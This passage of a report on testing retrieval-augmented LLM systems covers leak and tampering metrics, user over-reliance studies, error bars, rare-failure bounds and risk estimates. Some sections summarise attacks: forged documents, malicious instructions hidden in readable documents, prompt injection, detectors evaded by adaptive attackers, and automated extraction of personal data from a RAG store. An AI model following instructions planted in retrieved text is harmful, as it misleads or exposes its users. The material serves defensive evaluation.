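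The rule for judging success can change the result just as much. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful if a language model judges the answer informative and the retriever returned at least one target passage, so a harmless summary could count. A stricter rule can miss real leaks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an automatic search for exact answers found only 51.8% of the disclosures that human judges found. If such a search gave a leak rate of 10% with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 19%.

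Finally, the tester should report how well the same attack works without the defence. Liu and colleagues describe an attempt to reconstruct clinical notes from their stored vectors that scored only 0.009 out of 1 on an unprotected system, because the reconstruction tool couldn't handle medical language. A low score on a protected system would therefore not have shown that the defence worked.

### Tampered documents

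A system can keep every secret and still give answers from a forged document. To measure the integrity of the store, the tester asks the same questions before and after tampering with a copy of it:

tampering effect = (right answers that became wrong) / (right answers before tampering)

Suppose the planning system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The tester alters the documents behind 20 of those 90 answers, and 14 become wrong. The attack therefore spoils 70% of the targeted answers and 16% of all 90. These figures are useful only if the report also states how many documents the tester changed, because an attacker is much more likely to be able to replace one page than 20.

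Liu and colleagues found 47 papers on this property out of 118, more than on any other, but that includes papers on malicious instructions and on tracing answers to their sources. Researchers in this area also test against adaptive attackers more often. One detector of malicious documents missed up to about 96% of them when the attacker knew how it worked.

A planning system can show a low tampering effect because it ignores every amendment, including genuine ones that should change its answers. The tester therefore has to add genuine amendments too and count how many answers change as they should. If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine amendment, the LLM can't tell them apart from the text, so protection has to come from controlling who can add documents.

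Ward and Harguess distinguish outsiders, who must first find a way in, from insiders, who already have access to the documents and can skip the early stages of an attack. Some insiders do damage accidentally by uploading a file that nobody has checked. For the planning system, the tester can try to add a document from every type of account, and try to add one without the issuing headquarters' digital signature. These are again ordinary software tests that either pass or fail.

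The LLM still needs testing even if the system checks users' permissions, because those checks don't prevent attacks through documents that users are allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a document open to everyone can contain malicious instructions, which the model may follow.

### Lost questions and answers

For UCA 12 and UCA 15, the tester numbers every question and records when it leaves the planner's device, when it reaches the system, when the system answers it and when the answer appears on the screen. The planner's device needs its own log because the server has no record of a question that never arrives.

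lost question rate = (questions that never reached the system) / (questions sent)

lost answer rate = (answers that never reached the planner) / (answers the system wrote)

Suppose planners send 1,000 questions. The system receives 990 and writes 985 answers, of which 960 appear on the planners' screens. The planners see only that 4% of their questions went unanswered. The lost question rate is 1.0%, because 10 questions never reached the system, and the lost answer rate is 2.5%, because 25 of the 985 answers never reached the planners. The system received the other five questions but didn't answer them, so the developer should look for the cause among failures of the embedding model, the retriever and the LLM.

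Many services report availability instead, the share of time that the service works. An availability of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of failure in a 30-day month. Failures at night may not matter, but it could be serious if the interface fails whenever an amendment arrives and 30 officers log in at once. The tester should therefore repeat the count under a heavy load, which also gives some idea of how the interface would cope with a flood of requests from an attacker.

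A login that wrongly rejects an authorised planner can also look like an interface failure, because the question never reaches the system. Repairing the connection won't help. The log should record rejected logins separately so that the tester can count false denials.

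## What must be measured with human users?

Two behaviours on Schulker's list depend on what a person does with an answer: the human does not oversee the system's outputs (UCA 16), and the system does not give people easily usable responses (UCA 17). Suppose the system tells two officers that the bridge opens at four hours. One looks for amendments, finds the change to six hours and corrects the plan, while the other sends the column. The output is the same in both cases, so no score based on it can show the difference.

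Human review can fail to catch wrong answers, though developers often count on it. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) analysed a case in which a health system used a model to choose patients for a special care programme. The model enrolled the patients with the highest risk scores and referred others to doctors. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because its developers had trained it to predict costs from insurance claims. The doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias. Walsh and Schulker conclude that a human in the loop doesn't eliminate risk, because people may trust an algorithm too much or share its biases.

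A planner can share the system's error in the same way, because someone who read page 63 last week remembers "four hours" and the outdated answer looks right. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied STPA to the use of LLMs in safety engineering. They proposed validation practices and training for engineers, but noted that only further empirical research can show how well these measures work.

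### A randomised study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help people without medical training decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions for each scenario without knowing the intended answers.

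The team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, an LLM that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and for each one chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The team counted an answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. They collected 600 responses from each group.

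The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| Model | Alone: right level of care | Alone: relevant condition | In conversation: relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
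| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using LLMs. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care.

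### Where the information was lost

When tested alone, the models had the whole scenario, but in conversation they had only what the participant typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

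More information was lost between the model's reply and the participant's decision. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at least half of the conversations that mentioned one did not lead to a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

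Both kinds of loss could occur on a planning staff. An officer might ask when "the bridge" opens although the order mentions three bridges. The system might list all three opening times, and the officer might then copy the wrong one. A developer's test question would probably name the bridge, so the test would miss both the ambiguous question and the copying error.

To find out where the information is lost, a tester can give officers a task and count three things: how often the system answers a complete question correctly, how often the right answer appears when officers ask in their own words, and how often they use it correctly. A large drop between the first two counts suggests the system should ask which bridge the officer means. If the drop comes between the last two, the answers are probably hard to use.

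### Medical questions and simulated users

Tests without human users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

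The team then replaced the participants with another LLM, which played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated users did better than real people on both tasks, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

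The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios would cause trouble. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 percentage points higher on the level of care, real users scored only two to three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) nevertheless recommends testing with simulated patients before running costly human studies. This seems reasonable for rejecting systems, because a system that does badly with simulated users, who write clearly and read every word, is unlikely to do well with a tired officer. A good score with simulated users is much weaker evidence of how a system will do with real ones.

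Some people do well with LLMs. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students who used an LLM identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the general public which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to discard. A planning staff therefore can't predict how its officers will do from the students' results or from the public's poor results in Bean and colleagues' study. It has to test the system with the officers who will use it, including new arrivals who don't know the order.

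### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on LLMs beyond their warranted capabilities. For a single answer, over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A planner accepts an answer by using it in the plan, and rejects it by correcting it or looking up the information elsewhere.

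Suppose 20 planners each receive ten answers, eight right and two wrong. The table shows what they do with the 200 answers.

| | Planner accepts | Planner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 152 | 8 (under-reliance) |
| **Wrong answer** | 26 (over-reliance) | 14 |

Two rates describe the result:

rejection rate for wrong answers = (wrong answers that users reject) / (wrong answers shown) = 14/40 = 35%

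acceptance rate for right answers = (right answers that users accept) / (right answers shown) = 152/160 = 95%

Neither rate is enough by itself. Planners who reject every answer have a perfect rejection rate for wrong answers, but they make the system useless. Combining the two rates into one figure hides how often planners accept wrong answers. The planners in the table made the right choice for 166 of the 200 answers, or 83%, although they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Planners who accepted every answer without reading it would have reached 80%.

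*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that an answer can also be partly right. The tester can count such an answer as wrong if it would lead the user to a different decision from the one the order requires. A misspelt place name might not matter, but a wrong opening time would.

### Trust and satisfaction

A questionnaire is easier to run than a test of this kind, but it measures trust rather than reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the two, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. Two planning staffs might both rate their trust in the system at four out of five, while one rejects 14 of 40 wrong answers and the other rejects two. A rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because it is good only if the system deserves it.

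Another problem with satisfaction scores is that people usually give them before they know whether the answer was right. Jake Moffatt would probably have rated Air Canada's chatbot highly until the airline refused the refund. Similarly, a planner who accepts the answer "four hours" will be satisfied until the column reaches the river and the error becomes apparent.

Charnetzki and Pomales leave misplaced reliance to user tests, which they treat as part of assessing trust. Trust assessments can help explain why planners ignore the system or never check it, but the staff still needs the two reliance rates to know how often they do so.

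### Answers that people can use

Planners can accept a right answer and still get it wrong. For UCA 17, the tester therefore shows officers right answers, asks them to do something with each one, and calculates

correct-use rate = (right answers that users apply correctly) / (right answers shown)

For the bridge, the task might be to write down the clock time when the column should arrive. Suppose the operation begins at 04:00. One version of the system answers "six hours after the operation begins", and 15 of 20 officers write 10:00. Another answers "10:00, six hours after the operation begins", and 19 of another 20 officers write 10:00. Both versions are 100% accurate, but the correct-use rate is 75% for the first and 95% for the second.

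The tester should also measure how long officers take to get from question to decision, and compare this with officers who have only the order and an ordinary search function. Without a control group, Bean and colleagues couldn't have known whether the LLMs helped. A planning system saves little time if officers take eight minutes per question with it and nine without it, and it is even less useful if they also make more mistakes with it.

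### Do citations help users to catch errors?

Many developers add links to sources so that users can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians used a RAG system that answers questions about skin diseases. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw the system's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their original choice.

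The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues measured reliance only in cases where it could change the result. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the system's right answer in 64.3% of cases, and physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 64.6% of cases where the system was wrong. The next table splits both rates by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported the system's answer.

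| | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the system's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted the system's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations that plainly didn't support the answer worked well as a warning. When the citations seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that a citation on the right topic may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verified.

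The experiment's resistance rates rest on only 48 decisions, and it had no group without citations. The researchers also did not control how convincing the citations were, so the physicians may have found weak evidence convincing mainly on questions where the wrong answer was already plausible.

Planners would probably find such errors even harder to catch. The physicians had already committed to an answer and had to judge every passage, but a planner who hasn't read the order has no answer of their own and may not open the link. Chanda and colleagues could also assume that no source truly supported a wrong answer, whereas page 63 does give the bridge's opening time as four hours.

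Warnings and statements of confidence have mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises laboratory studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and highlighting the model's confidence helped users catch errors. It adds that some measures slowed users down without reliably improving their choices. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with three measures against over-reliance. Each reduced it in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

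A warning can reduce over-reliance without benefiting the staff. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong. Each wrong answer that a planner accepts wastes 100 minutes, and each rejected answer takes ten minutes to look up.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 7 × 100 + 7 × 10 = 770 |
| Warning on every answer | 5 of 10 | 22 of 90 | 5 × 100 + 27 × 10 = 770 |

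The warning reduces the share of wrong answers that planners accept from 70% to 50%, but they lose as much time as before because they also look up 18 more right answers. The warning would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer wasted more than 100 minutes. The staff could not work this out from a report that gave only the fall in over-reliance.

### Are user studies too slow?

Developers may object that a user study is out of date before it ends. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data on 14 October 2024, posted a preprint in April 2025, and published the paper in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, almost 16 months after the last response. In January 2026, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI launched a feature that gives health guidance directly to the public. Bean and colleagues' study doesn't show how well people use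 that product or any other recent one.

Newer models may well ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly. But the models in the study already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, so more medical knowledge could have closed only a small part of the gap. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

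Much of the delay also came after the test. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in under eight weeks. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in working clinics that enrolled patients for about 12 weeks and analysed 9,347 visits. A developer who tests a system for internal use can act on the results as soon as they are in.

A smaller test can be even faster if the tester already knows which answers are wrong. Chanda and colleagues registered their plan on 6 June 2026, before collecting any data, and posted their results in August. They expected each physician to take 20 to 30 minutes.

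### Tests with seeded errors

A planning staff can run its own small test by seeding errors, which means deliberately mixing wrong answers in with right ones. The table of 200 answers above could come from such a test, which would take ten hours of the planners' time at half an hour each. The staff should run the test as an exercise, so that no wrong answer gets into a real plan, and tell the planners afterwards which answers were wrong.

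The seeded errors should resemble those the system makes. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong answers give an old figure and link to a genuine page that contains it, and the other 20 give a figure that doesn't appear on the linked page. Planners reject two answers of the first kind and 12 of the second. The overall rejection rate is 35%, but the rate is 10% for outdated figures and 60% for invented ones. Reminding planners to open the link might help them catch invented figures, but for outdated ones the developer would do better to display each amendment beside the paragraph it changes.

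If planners reject 35% of 40 wrong answers, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 22% to 50%. The range is even wider because answers from the same planner are not independent. A test of this size cannot distinguish 35% from 40%, but it can refute a claim that planners catch nine errors in ten.

Planners probably catch a smaller share of wrong answers in daily use than in an exercise. Planners in an exercise know that somebody is watching, and one wrong answer in five may make them suspicious. If the real system is wrong once in 50 answers, they have less reason to keep checking. The tester can include fewer errors to make the exercise more realistic, but then needs more answers or more planners to get a useful estimate.

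### Corrections in daily use

Logs from daily use show how people behave outside tests. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of those cases and continued without visible doubt in the rest.

This figure doesn't mean that users caught 28.7% of the errors. Biswas and Lin didn't determine which answers were wrong, and a user can dispute a right answer. The records also omit anything that happened outside the conversation, such as a user opening a source. The figures exclude users who left without replying. An automatic classifier sorted the replies. A reviewer who checked a sample agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the classifier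 missed.

Users also had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

The planning system's developers can keep better records because they control the interface. They can log which links a planner opens and add a button for reporting a wrong answer. They still can't interpret the number of reports without knowing the number of errors, because 20 reports in a month could mean that the system gave 20 wrong answers or 200.

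To find out, someone who knows the order can check a random sample of answers by hand. If 16 of 400 sampled answers are wrong and planners reported or corrected four of those, the rejection rate for wrong answers is 25%. This method doesn't require seeding errors. The estimate is rough, but the staff can repeat the check every month. If reports fall while the share of wrong answers in the sample stays the same, planners are probably checking less.

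## How do scores become an estimate of risk?

Testing the planning system gives a developer the rates of wrong answers, missed amendments, late answers, leaks, and errors that planners catch. The staff needs to know how often the system will contribute to a loss. The developer can combine the rates to estimate this, but first has to establish what each one measures.

### Metrics that share a name

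*AISafetyBenchExplorer*, published in April 2026, lists 195 safety benchmarks and records how many of them define their metrics. Familiar names cover quite different measurements:

- **Accuracy** can be the share of prompts that a content filter classifies correctly, the share of short factual questions that a model answers correctly, or how often a model follows explicit rules.
- **Safety score** means not leaking forbidden information in one benchmark. In another it is an average of several properties with equal weights, and in a third it is a weighted score for medical safety.
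- **Refusal rate** is good when it is high on harmful requests and bad when it is high on harmless ones.
- **Attack success rate** can count every successful attempt or count each attack strategy once. Some versions also grade how severe the result is.

The catalogue gives examples of such clashes but no count, so it doesn't show how common they are.

The same answers can also produce very different scores within one benchmark. NESSiE pairs each task in which a model should withhold information with one in which it should provide it. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on withholding but gets none of the pairs right. A model that does 90% of each kind of task correctly could get both right in 80% to 90% of the pairs.

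For the planning system, "2% wrong" might mean 2% of answers or 2% of the claims in them. If it means claims, the share of wrong answers could be much higher. Before using a rate in a calculation, the developer should write down what it counts, who or what judged the answers, and which questions are in the denominator.

### From wrong answers to bad decisions

Suppose planners ask *N* questions a month. A share *c* of these are critical to a decision, the system answers a share *e* of the critical questions wrongly, and planners fail to notice a share *u* of those wrong answers. Then

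bad decisions a month = *N* × *c* × *e* × *u*

If a system receives 10,000 questions a month, 20% of them are critical, it answers 2% of those wrongly, and half of the errors go unnoticed, it leads to 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 20 bad decisions a month.

This estimate is correct only if the 2% error rate holds for critical questions. If the system gets 6% of those wrong, the result is 60 bad decisions. The overall rate would still be 2% if the system got 1% of the other questions wrong (0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 1% = 2%). A developer who used the overall rate would then underestimate the number of bad decisions by a factor of three.

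The share of unnoticed errors can also differ between critical questions and the rest. In all four cases in the table, the system gets 2% of all questions wrong and planners miss half of all errors.

| Wrong answers to critical questions | Share of these that planners miss | Bad decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 8 |
| 2% | 50% | 20 |
| 6% | 50% | 60 |
| 6% | 70% | 84 |

The first case might occur if planners check more carefully when a lot depends on the answer. The last might occur if most critical errors involve amended times and boundaries, where the link leads to a genuine but outdated page. In every case planners miss 100 wrong answers a month. Any number of these could concern critical questions, so the averages alone show only that there are between 0 and 100 bad decisions a month. To narrow that range, the tester has to measure both the error rate and the planners' detection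 rate on critical questions.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the system gets 15% of questions about amended paragraphs wrong and 0.5% of the rest. If amended paragraphs make up 10% of the test, the overall error rate is about 2%. In the days after a large amendment, 40% of the planners' questions might concern amended paragraphs, which would raise the rate to 6.3%. A tester who has kept the two rates separate can recalculate the overall rate for any mix.

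Public benchmarks can differ from real use in more than their mix of questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur also points out that if a test almost never includes a certain kind of question, passing it puts no limit on how often the system fails on that kind. This point is logical and doesn't depend on the similarity figures.

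### Error bars

Even a test with the right mix contains only some of the questions that planners could ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger set and applies standard statistical formulas to them. If a share *s* of *n* answers is wrong, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

interval = *s* ± 1.96 × SE

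Suppose the system gets 20 of 1,000 critical questions wrong. The error rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points and a 95% interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. The estimate of 20 bad decisions a month then becomes a range from 11 to 29, even if the other factors are exactly right.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a tester writes ten questions about each amendment, a retriever that misses one amendment may fail on all ten of its questions. Miller groups such questions into clusters and calculates a larger standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

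Kaur uses a common approximation. With *m* questions in each cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the effective number of questions is

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten questions per amendment and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.8% and 3.2%. Asking one question ten times creates a cluster in the same way. Miller recommends asking each question repeatedly and averaging its scores. This reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but doesn't replace a wider range of questions.

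Miller also recommends comparing two versions question by question. Suppose version A gets 32 of 400 questions wrong and version B gets 20 of the same questions wrong. If the tester treats the two results as independent, the interval for the 3-point difference runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If B corrects 14 of A's errors and makes two new ones, the paired interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, which is good evidence that B is better. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies these methods to evaluation results.

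Detecting a small improvement in a low failure rate requires a large test. According to Kaur, an unpaired comparison of two models needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### When no test fails

If no answer is wrong, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester knew the failure rate exactly. A different calculation is necessary. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

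(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound, known as the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983. Kaur gives the exact numbers of tests needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

About 300 tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. A smaller test can easily miss a rare failure. Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench.

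A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one failure needs 473 questions instead of 299 to support a bound of 1%.

The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the result, not an estimate of the rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, so they can't be used to tell whether further training made failures rarer. The paper's method makes failures more common by reversing the training's effect on the model's output scores, measures the raised failure rate, and uses it to estimate the normal one. Staff who buy a finished system probably don't have the access this requires.

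The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- **The questions are a random sample of real use.** Otherwise the bound applies only to questions like those in the test.
- **The tests are independent.** If 300 questions concern 30 amendments and all ten questions about an amendment pass or fail together, there are only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. The same applies to attacks. Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.
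- **The judge notices every failure.** If it catches only half, the bound for 300 clean tests is 2%.
- **The system stays the same.** A new embedding model or a new order can change the failure rate.
- **The tester decides on the number of tests beforehand.** A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If the tester keeps trying new sets of 300 until one is clean, the chance of success within ten sets is about 40%.

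Repairing the system and retesting it on the same 300 questions is no better, because the developer has now fitted the system to those questions. The tester needs new questions to support a claim about the repaired system.

Testers who want to stop when the results look good enough need an upper limit on risk that accounts for that choice. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes one for the probability of failures not yet seen in testing. The method updates the limit as results come in, keeping it loose enough to hold with high probability whenever the tester stops. Testing can end once the limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

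Testing components separately still takes a large number of tests. Suppose the LLM passes 300 tests, and so does a second program that checks its answers. Each failure rate is probably below 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10,000 only if the programs fail independently, and they may fail on the same questions, for example because neither received the amendment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound that doesn't assume independence. Under that bound, the 600 tests can only support a claim that the system's failure rate is below about 0.5%, the same as 600 tests of the whole system.

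### How much harm each error does

The calculation so far treats all bad decisions as equal. To weigh them, the tester has to sort errors by what they could cause.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this for clinical notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked each of 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support counted as a hallucination. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note counted as an omission. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

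| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 191 of 12,999 note sentences | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two error rates have different denominators, so their ratio is a poor guide to how many errors a patient's note contains. Counting errors per note avoids this problem. Asgari and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A developer who worked only on hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in place.

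The averages also don't describe any one system, because they combine 18 experiments with different prompts and methods. One experiment produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, while another produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions. The researchers tested only GPT-4 and started from prompts written by Tortus AI, where they all worked.

They then rated risk by combining the severity of harm, from minor to catastrophic, with its likelihood, from very low to very high. "Very low" meant less than 1%, which could still be almost 100 errors a month for a planning system that answers 10,000 questions a month. A test with 25 notes can't establish that an error is this rare, since zero errors in 25 independent notes is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. Such scales help staff decide which errors to examine first, but staff who need a limit on losses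 have to use numbers.

If stakeholders can put a value on each type of error, the severity-weighted total is

expected loss = (errors of type 1 × average loss) + (errors of type 2 × average loss) + …

Suppose version A of the planning system makes 30 errors a month: 28 misspelt place names, which waste two minutes each, and two wrong crossing times, which waste 300 minutes each. Version B makes 12 errors, of which six are misspelt place names and six are wrong crossing times. A's errors waste 656 minutes a month and B's waste 1,812, so the version with fewer errors does more harm.

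An average severity can hide the same problem. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 visits and found that errors had a low potential for harm on average. A few severe errors could still make up most of the expected harm. Few researchers collect enough information to check this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients.

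### Turning attacks into money

Security teams often have to justify the cost of a safeguard by estimating the losses it would prevent. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) estimates these losses for a RAG service. The researchers filled the service's document store with 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, connected it to a small DeepSeek model, and attacked the service with an automatic testing tool.

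The calculation has three steps. The first turns *s* successful attacks in *n* attempts into a probability:

*P* = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, never gives exactly zero or one. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, so *P* is 51/52, or 98%.

The second step is to set a minimum, a most likely and a maximum loss. For personal data, these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, taken from an industry report on data breaches. In the third step, a program simulates 10,000 attacks. Each attack succeeds with probability *P*, and if it does, the program draws a loss from the range.

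The average result was a loss of $181,223. A reader can check this by hand. The mean of the researchers' triangular distribution is the average of its three values, here $185,000, and 98% of that is about $181,000.

Moulton and colleagues added up the expected losses for five types of attack and repeated the test with three safeguards. They assumed that each safeguard cost $30,000 and divided the reduction in loss by that cost.

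| Safeguard | Expected loss | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Removing names and numbers from retrieved text | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| Filtering finished answers | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The dollar figures depend on several generous assumptions. The researchers modelled access control by making the personal data unreachable, so the test couldn't reveal wrong permission labels. They also left out the cost of blocking people who should have access. The filter did badly in the one configuration they tried, but it might do better with different rules.

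The most important missing factor is how often attacks occur. The total assumes one attack of each type, while the $30,000 cost is annual. Access control reduces the loss by $294,746, so it pays for itself only if the service suffers this set of attacks more often than about once in ten years. A planning staff would need to estimate that frequency for its own service.

The ranking of the safeguards is more reliable than the amounts because it would stay the same under a wide range of loss values. Access control stopped all the attempts to extract personal data, all the direct prompt injections, and most of the attacks hidden in retrieved text. Removing names and numbers stopped only the attempts to extract personal data, and filtering stopped none of the three.

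### How deeply to test

A developer can't run 30,000 tests for every behaviour. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes matching the depth of testing to the consequences of failure. The framework divides risks into six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and misuse. It assigns tests to each category and shows how they apply to an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software.

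Guidance that affects clinical work and features with access to sensitive data should be tested extensively. A feature that only rephrases documentation can start with a smaller set of tests. In the planning system, questions about unit boundaries and crossing times would need the extensive tests, and questions about report format could start with the smaller set.

Switching to a new LLM provider might require the full set of regression tests plus new attacks, while a small change to the prompt might need only part of the set. Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases, including past failures, and running it after every change to the model, the prompts or the documents. This is a good way to catch old faults that return, but a developer who wants to use the rule of three still needs a random sample of new questions.

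Zhou also wants organisations to link test results to actions, such as blocking a release or asking for further review. The framework sets no thresholds, and nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations.

### Setting a threshold before the test

The developer can find a threshold by running the earlier calculation backwards. Suppose the staff accepts at most ten bad decisions a month. With 10,000 questions, 20% of them critical, and half of the errors unnoticed, the system may get at most 1% of critical questions wrong:

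*e* = 10 / (10,000 × 0.20 × 0.5) = 1%

If the staff isn't sure that planners notice half of the errors, it should assume they miss more. Assuming they miss 80%, for example, lowers the limit to about 0.6%.

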